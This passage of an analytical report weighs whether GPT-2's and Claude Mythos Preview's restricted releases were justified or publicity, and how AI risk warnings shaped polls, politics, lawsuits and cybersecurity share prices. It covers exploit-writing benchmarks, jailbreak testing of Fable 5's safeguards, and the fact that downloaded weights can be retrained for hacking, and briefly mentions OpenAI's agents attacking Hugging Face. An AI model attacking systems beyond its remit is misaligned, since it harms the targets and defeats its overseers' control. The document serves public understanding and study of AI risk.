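The public didn't have the full model during those nine months, so the lack of misuse might mean only that withholding it had worked. The 774-million-parameter version is a better test. It had been public since August, and readers gave its text 6.72 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.91 for the full model. If OpenAI could find no misuse of a model almost as convincing, the full model was probably not very dangerous either. But OpenAI didn't have that evidence in February, and it delayed the full release partly to collect it.

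GPT-2 is also a poor example of fear used as marketing. OpenAI had no product based on it to sell. The attention may have helped the company recruit, and its post about the model ended by saying it was hiring. But OpenAI also pointed out that other people could copy the model, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted the model to sound uniquely frightening.

### The leak and the announcement of Mythos

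The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident. On 26 March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software. One of the files was a draft blog post that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also said the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic planned to offer it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software.

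The leak shows that Anthropic was already planning to restrict the model before any publicity began. It doesn't reveal what the company thought in private, because Anthropic had written the draft for publication. The remark about expense is more useful to a sceptic, because a company that can't afford to serve everybody has a reason to limit access even if the model is harmless.

Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million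 to open-source security groups.

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding software vulnerabilities and at writing exploits, the programs that attack them. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

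*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Anthropic's researchers, named this ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

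### What the sceptics doubted

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so the researchers published cryptographic hashes of some reports instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the vulnerability is real.

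The announcement also didn't give an overall false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that aren't real. Without one, "thousands of vulnerabilities" is hard to interpret, because a program could catch every flaw by flagging every line of code, and its reports would be useless. Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic had screened the reports before the contractors saw them.

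Anthropic also decided who could try the model, and some of those it chose had a stake in its success. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, all offer Claude through their cloud services. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The scheme therefore also introduced large companies to an expensive product.

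Security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that many journalists had repeated the claim uncritically. Some coverage stayed close to Anthropic's language. The leaked draft had warned of "an upcoming wave of models", and Platformer wrote in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that "the wave crashed onto the shore".

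Sceptics also pointed to Anthropic's coming share sale. The company filed confidentially to go public less than two months after the announcement, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell after the leak, which showed that investors were paying attention. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because a company preparing to list can gain from almost any impressive announcement, whether or not it is true.

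### What testers and maintainers found

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

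Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined public evidence from about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal based on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

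Schneier's objection was about finding vulnerabilities, where the evidence supports him much more strongly. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given many software makers a large budget for finding them, and a team that searches harder will find more with almost any model. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

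Software maintainers had very different experiences with the model. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that his team had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release after trying an early version. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," he added, as quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had found less than a tenth as many with Opus 4.6 in an earlier release. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. They received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

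Anthropic supplied some of the missing false-positive figures on 22 May. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 vulnerabilities in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings, so more than a third were either less serious than the model had rated them or not flaws at all.

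The severity ratings looked worse again when software maintainers judged them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities after nearly five months. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own code, and they reviewed a different sample from the one Anthropic's contractors reviewed in April. Still, Anthropic had used the contractors' 89% agreement to estimate that there were thousands more serious vulnerabilities, and that figure now looks like a poor guide to the rest.

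Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones, which made him doubt that false alarms were as rare as Anthropic said. That comparison is a little unfair, because writing and testing a repair takes much longer than withdrawing a report, and the 247 were only 9% of the ledger's findings. Still, contradictory totals are poor evidence to offer critics who have been asking for proof.

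### How long the restriction lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale and described its safeguards as "now robust enough". The company had filed to go public about a week earlier, and the timing helped the sceptics' case.

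The innocent explanation is that the last tests finished that week, or that the first statement was slightly out of date when it appeared. Even then, readers of that statement would have thought the release was much further away than it was.

The safeguards were real. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, they passed it to an older and weaker model. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards on any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Fable 5 then withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. So the public was getting a Mythos-class model without most of its hacking ability, which is what Anthropic had said in April it eventually hoped to offer. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so lower running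 costs may also have helped to end the restriction.

How soon other people got hacking ability comparable to Mythos's depends on what counts as comparable. GPT-5.5 was out by June, but it was clearly behind Mythos at writing exploits. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra, which it placed at the Critical level, with safeguards meant to block attackers.

Models that anyone can download are a greater concern, because users can run them without the developer's supervision. In July, the American and British governments tested one of the strongest, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step network attack, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview, which reached step 22. Its successor,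 Kimi K3.1 Pro, was far stronger at hacking, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders a lead of at least three months, and perhaps nearly seven, over people using downloadable models.

### Moonshot's cut to its own model

Moonshot tried to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing it to everyone, whereas Anthropic built a model with strong hacking skills and limited who could use them. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the model's trial-and-error practice tasks, but kept general programming. The company said it did not want its downloadable models to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

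To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
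| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also made it perform worse than a model that people could already download, which the uncut version would have beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so an attacker who switched from K3 would gain far more from the general improvement than the cuts took away. Programming and hacking overlap so much that a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other.

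If a model never learned a skill, a clever prompt can't unlock it, as one might with a skill blocked only by a filter. However, anyone who has the weights can train the model further on hacking material, and Moonshot can't stop them or recall the files. Anthropic can strengthen its filters or ban a user at any time, but it can also loosen the filters, so the public has to trust it more.

Moonshot's motives are open to the same doubts as Anthropic's. A week before the launch, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have cut the model's hacking skills to comply with these rules. By announcing the cuts, it also told customers how strong the uncut model was. But it published a lower score than it could have achieved, along with the figure needed to calculate how much it had given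 up. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the account frank and unusual for a product launch.

### Scoring the two delays

Delaying a model's release can protect people and also bring the company publicity, so evidence of publicity doesn't show the delay was unnecessary. The delay was justified if the model had a dangerous ability that attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere, and if the delay gave somebody time to prepare. It looks more like a publicity device if outsiders can't confirm the ability, if the company lifts the restriction when that suits its business, and if the company lost nothing by waiting.

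| Question | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Did outside tests confirm the ability? | Partly. Readers found its text nearly as credible as real news, with a person choosing some samples | Yes for writing exploits. Its advantage in finding vulnerabilities is unclear |
| Was it hard to get elsewhere? | Partly. More than five groups had built copies, but none had published a full-sized one by August | Yes for exploits, by about seven months |
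| Did others use the time to prepare? | Partly. Researchers studied misuse and ways of detecting fake text | Partly. Firefox fixed 271 flaws, but most of the findings in the public ledger were still unfixed |
| Did the company lift the restriction for the reasons it had given? | Yes. It released each size after reviewing the evidence on the last | Partly. The safeguards held up, but a week earlier the company had said that they didn't exist yet |
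| Did waiting cost the company more than it gained? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Could outsiders check the company's account? | Yes, once anyone could download the model | Partly. The British government tested it, but the public records conflict |

The first two questions matter most, because withholding a harmless or widely available model protects nobody. Mythos does better than GPT-2 on both. Its ability to write exploits justified restricting it, even though Anthropic's claims about finding serious vulnerabilities went further than the evidence. Withholding GPT-2 was a reasonable precaution against a danger that turned out to be small, and OpenAI was more open about its doubts than Anthropic was about Mythos.

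This weakens the marketing view but does not refute it. Critics who said that Mythos's capabilities were invented were wrong about exploits, but Anthropic may still have benefited from the warning or timed the end of the restriction to its advantage. Anthropic could answer part of the charge about timing by publishing when Fable 5's safeguards passed their final tests. A date between 2 and 9 June would support the company's account. A date in May would mean that Anthropic was telling the public it lacked safeguards when it already had them.

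## What warnings do to public opinion, press coverage and government

Whether warnings feed hype depends on how people react to them, whatever Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos. A warning might distract people from the harms AI does now, excite them about the technology, or make them want governments to restrain it. The evidence about distraction is much better than the evidence about excitement.

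### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three survey experiments to test directly whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups only in topic.

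Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The headlines about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. These increases were modest, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range, but participants had read only five headlines.

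Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, it also rose slightly, by 0.18 points. In the third, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that the present harms were more likely, even if they had just read about extinction.

One result in the second study did suggest that warnings distract people from present harms. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none of the effects were real. Once they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. So frightening headlines probably distract individual readers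 very little, if at all.

The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can worry about as many things as they like, but Congress can hold only so many hearings and a charity has a fixed budget. Extinction risk could therefore crowd out other subjects in these institutions even if nobody's personal concerns had changed. The distraction argument assumes that attention is fixed, which seems to be wrong for newspaper readers but might be right for a committee chair.

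### Whether warnings make AI more attractive

For a warning to feed hype, people must not only fear AI but also conclude that it is powerful, and then want to buy it or invest in it. Hoes and Gilardi found that readers came to think AI more capable of catastrophe, which is the closest thing to experimental support for the idea that warnings make AI seem powerful. However, they asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixed power with probability. Someone might have given a higher rating because they now thought AI was stronger, or because they now thought its makers were careless.

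The second study also included questions about how powerful AI seemed and how people felt about it, but the article doesn't report the answers. None of the three studies measured whether people would pay for an AI product or buy shares in a company that makes one.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers studying subjects such as nuclear energy and gene technology have found that the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. If the same is true of AI, a frightening warning should make it less appealing. But this is a correlation, and warnings about AI are unusual because the same ability can make AI both dangerous and useful.

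People can fear AI and still use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults by the Pew Research Center. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys.

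In the same survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said that they hurt it. People therefore had an ordinary reason to use chatbots, and their use doesn't show that fear attracted them. A better test would give two groups the same facts about a new model, add the developer's warning for only one group, and ask everyone what they would pay for a subscription. Until someone runs such a test, there is no good evidence that warnings excite ordinary customers, though investors may react differently.

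### Who finds a warning persuasive

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

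The 89 people who completed both surveys gave an average 50.5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Afterwards the average was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
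|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Warnings could have a large effect on the general public if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, since most people have never heard the arguments in full. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they may not be typical of the public. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys.

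The study also had no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have changed their answers because they felt that the speaker or the rest of the audience expected it. A second audience that heard a sceptic would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of any confident lecture. Two experts changing their minds is too few to show that expertise protects anyone from persuasion.

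The speaker's identity probably matters too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, an incident most participants had never heard of. This version was much more persuasive and horrified many of them.

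These were focus groups, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment. Still, it is some evidence against the view that executives can frighten the public at will. The groups also supported specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They didn't believe many of the promises in a rival script about AI's benefits, so promoting AI wasn't working very well either.

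### What moved the polls

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, using results up to June 2026 from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
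| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was spreading quickly then, and executives were giving their first widely reported warnings, so we can't tell from the figures which of the two worried people. The total has hardly changed since then, although the warnings have continued.

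Although the total is flat, concern since 2023 has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Warnings of extinction apply to everybody, so they don't explain this split well. Expected job losses better explain the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, while among people aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69% to 72%.

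Pew's survey ended before the July break-ins and the September warnings. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the 55% in March. The March figure was 11 points higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The public had therefore turned against AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and on this measure his warning and the ones that followed did not make opinion more negative.

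They may have had more effect on fear of extinction, but the polls are hard to compare. Each of these asked about it in a different way:

- In October 2025, 53% of adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, adds that only 6% put AI among their top two issues.
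- In mid-September, 63% feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).
- In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Fear appears to have more than doubled between June and mid-September, but measured from October 2025 the rise is ten points. Much of either difference could come from the wording, because it is easier to be "concerned" about something that "could" happen than to call it likely.

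YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This fits what Engagious found about executives' warnings, though liberals may also have become more hostile to technology companies for other reasons.

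The warnings have not improved the public image of the AI company leaders who give them, even if the leaders were using fear for that purpose. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Jobs, electricity bills and data centres

Most of the other explanations for hostility to AI concern things that people can already see or expect to see soon. Jobs come up in almost every survey. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

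AI also needs data centres, which use a lot of electricity. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% of voters named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named lost jobs. By September, polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov found that at least 71% of people opposed a data centre in their area. Lichtenberg notes that fewer people oppose a nuclear plant. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

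Parents also worry about AI. Engagious found widespread concern about its effects on children's education and development, even among people who didn't think it was reducing their own intelligence.

Warnings may still have had some influence. Someone who has heard that AI might end the world may be less willing to accept a data centre nearby. But people can object to their electricity bills without having a view on superintelligence, and their hostility grew at times when extinction was not the main story. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, the month before Coxon's post.

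### Press coverage and the reach of Coxon's post

Broad studies of news coverage give mixed support to the claim that the press amplifies companies' warnings, though critics can cite individual articles that do so. Brauner and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Fast and Horvitz examined three decades of New York Times coverage and found it generally more positive than negative. Other researchers found that news reports often stressed AI's benefits and played down its risks, which encouraged readers to see AI as superior to people. Positive coverage can therefore exaggerate AI's abilities just as easily as warnings can.

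Coverage seems to have become more negative later. Sanguinetti and Palomo compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found more coverage and more negative sentiment after it. They also found that articles often presented AI as beyond human control. But these studies predate the events of 2026, and they don't show how much of the coverage began with a company's warning.

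Reporters can also credit warnings with effects they may not have had. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented a September poll by Politico as a sign that most Americans believed what AI's leaders were telling them. But eleven months earlier, more than half had already told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, seven months before Coxon, warning that "the world is in peril". His post reached about a million views in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, partly because colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Lichtenberg adds that the public was much more willing to listen. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, according to three organisations,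 around the time Sharma left.

If Lichtenberg is right, anger about present problems, such as electricity bills, helped a warning about extinction find an audience. The usual argument that such warnings distract from present problems would then have the relationship backwards.

He also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they come across it, so they repeat it, and others then see it more often too. A cascade can start because a few large accounts happened to share a post early, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore not evidence of whether Coxon was right. It also doesn't measure how many people he persuaded, since someone who scrolled past the post in disgust may count as a view.

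### Restraint by politicians

Senators responded to the September warnings within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues, Axios reported. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place. Their reaction is the best evidence that warnings can restrain the industry instead of promoting it, because earlier resignations had produced no similar response.

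The public, though, had favoured restraint for some time. In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). A survey that autumn by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported stopping development until it was proved safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that after the September warnings, Americans still wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The warnings seem to have had less effect on voters' views than on what politicians were willing to say.

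Some of the restraint came earlier and for other reasons. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed data centres but moved to pause or restrict them over the summer.

The midterm elections in November gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The most widely read extinction warning so far had appeared two months before the elections, so this counts against the idea that such warnings draw political attention away from present harms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry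 did poorly, groups favouring safety rules did well, and strong legislation had become much more likely.

Congress has not yet passed any of the three main AI proposals. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, they differ a good deal in how far they would restrain companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do without being told to. To become law, any of these bills would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

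It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the bills. The July break-ins gave legislators a concrete reason to act, and Engagious found that an incident of this kind persuaded people whom executives could not. The warnings may have had more influence on what the bills proposed. Amodei, for instance, had asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and the SAFE AI Act includes a version of that idea. Anyone who suspects regulatory capture will see this as a reason to read the draft closely.

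If fear brings restraint, we would expect investors to want less of it. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) claimed in June that investors did want less. It cited Cal Newport as reporting that some investors had privately asked founders to stop frightening the customers they needed, and it predicted that companies would quietly stop talking about extinction before selling shares. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a marketing website, so it deserves little weight. The prediction seemed wrong at first, since Anthropic's staff and chief executive gave some of their starkest warnings that September, weeks before the company's listing. Anthropic's prospectus fit the prediction better, as it contained little about existential risk.

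### Warnings as evidence against the companies

Plaintiffs can also use a company's warnings against it in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

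If the companies say that their leaders meant the warnings, they help to show that they knew of a grave danger and carried on, but if they say that the leaders were exaggerating, they concede what critics of hype have claimed for years. They can argue instead that the warnings concern future models, that their safeguards reduce the risk, or that the danger would be greater if they left the field to others. The plaintiffs will need evidence beyond quotations to prove that the danger is real.

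The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is more about safety claims. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation began in the summer, before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused it.

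A company's warnings could still affect how the commission treats it. The commission can act against deceptive practices, and a reassuring statement to customers looks worse if the same company was expressing alarm elsewhere. The comparison is fair only when both statements are about the same system. Evan Hubinger's warning was about superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict a claim that the current Claude model is low risk, but an internal message saying that the current model was out of control would.

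Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. A company using fear to promote itself would have to weigh such costs against the attention it gained. But lawsuits that quote warnings also penalise candour, because executives who keep the same fears private give plaintiffs less to quote. If company lawyers reach that conclusion, executives may publish fewer essays about catastrophe and discuss it only in the risk sections of financial filings.

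## What warnings do to share prices and fundraising

Investors' reactions to news are easier to study than customers' because they show up in share prices within hours. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, so economists try to remove those movements before estimating the effect of the news.

### How to measure the effect of news

An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market doesn't explain:

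*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

A share's expected return on a given day is roughly the market's return multiplied by the share's beta, which measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. If the market falls by 1%, a share with a beta of 1.5 should fall by about 1.5%.

CrowdStrike, a large American cybersecurity company, is a good example. News of the Claude Mythos leak came out on Thursday 26 March 2026, and the first full day of trading afterwards was Friday 27 March. CrowdStrike's share price fell from $392.33 on the Thursday to $369.95 on the Friday, according to Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 108.31 points on the Friday to 6,368.85, according to AM 920 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). Lightyear's *CrowdStrike Holdings/$CRWD* lists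 the company's beta as 1.09.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual return | 369.95 / 392.33 − 1 | −5.7% |
| Market return | 6,368.85 / 6,477.16 − 1 | −1.7% |
| Expected return | 1.09 × −1.67% | −1.8% |
| Abnormal return | −5.70% − (−1.82%) | −3.9% |

Almost a third of the fall was therefore what we would expect on a day when the war with Iran and rising oil prices were pulling down the whole market. The rest took about $3.9 billion off CrowdStrike's value. The choice of beta makes little difference, since the 1.07 given in CapEdge's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Share Price* produces the same abnormal return to one decimal place.

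CrowdStrike's shares are volatile, and the abnormal return of −3.9% was not much larger than their typical daily move of about 2.9% in the weeks before the leak. The shares had also fallen by 5.2% on 24 March, two days before anyone outside Anthropic had read about Mythos. By 31 March they were back within 1% of their price before the leak, though the wider market may have helped.

The calculation also can't separate the leak's effect from that of other news about the same company. *CrowdStrike Slides 7% Today as AI Rivals Intensify Pressure* (Moadel, 2026) mentions a disappointing sales forecast from earlier in the month and a new security product from the software company Databricks. But *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%* (Nath, 2026) reports that the iShares Cybersecurity ETF, which holds shares in many security companies, fell by 4.5% that day. CrowdStrike did only slightly worse than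 the fund, so most of its fall probably came from industry-wide news, and the leak is the best candidate.

### Three falls in cybersecurity shares

Published figures for 27 March differ mainly because reporters checked the price at different times. Moadel's 7% is from the morning, when the shares were at about $365. Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, reported 5% shortly before noon. Someone could therefore exaggerate or play down the market's reaction by choosing which figure to cite.

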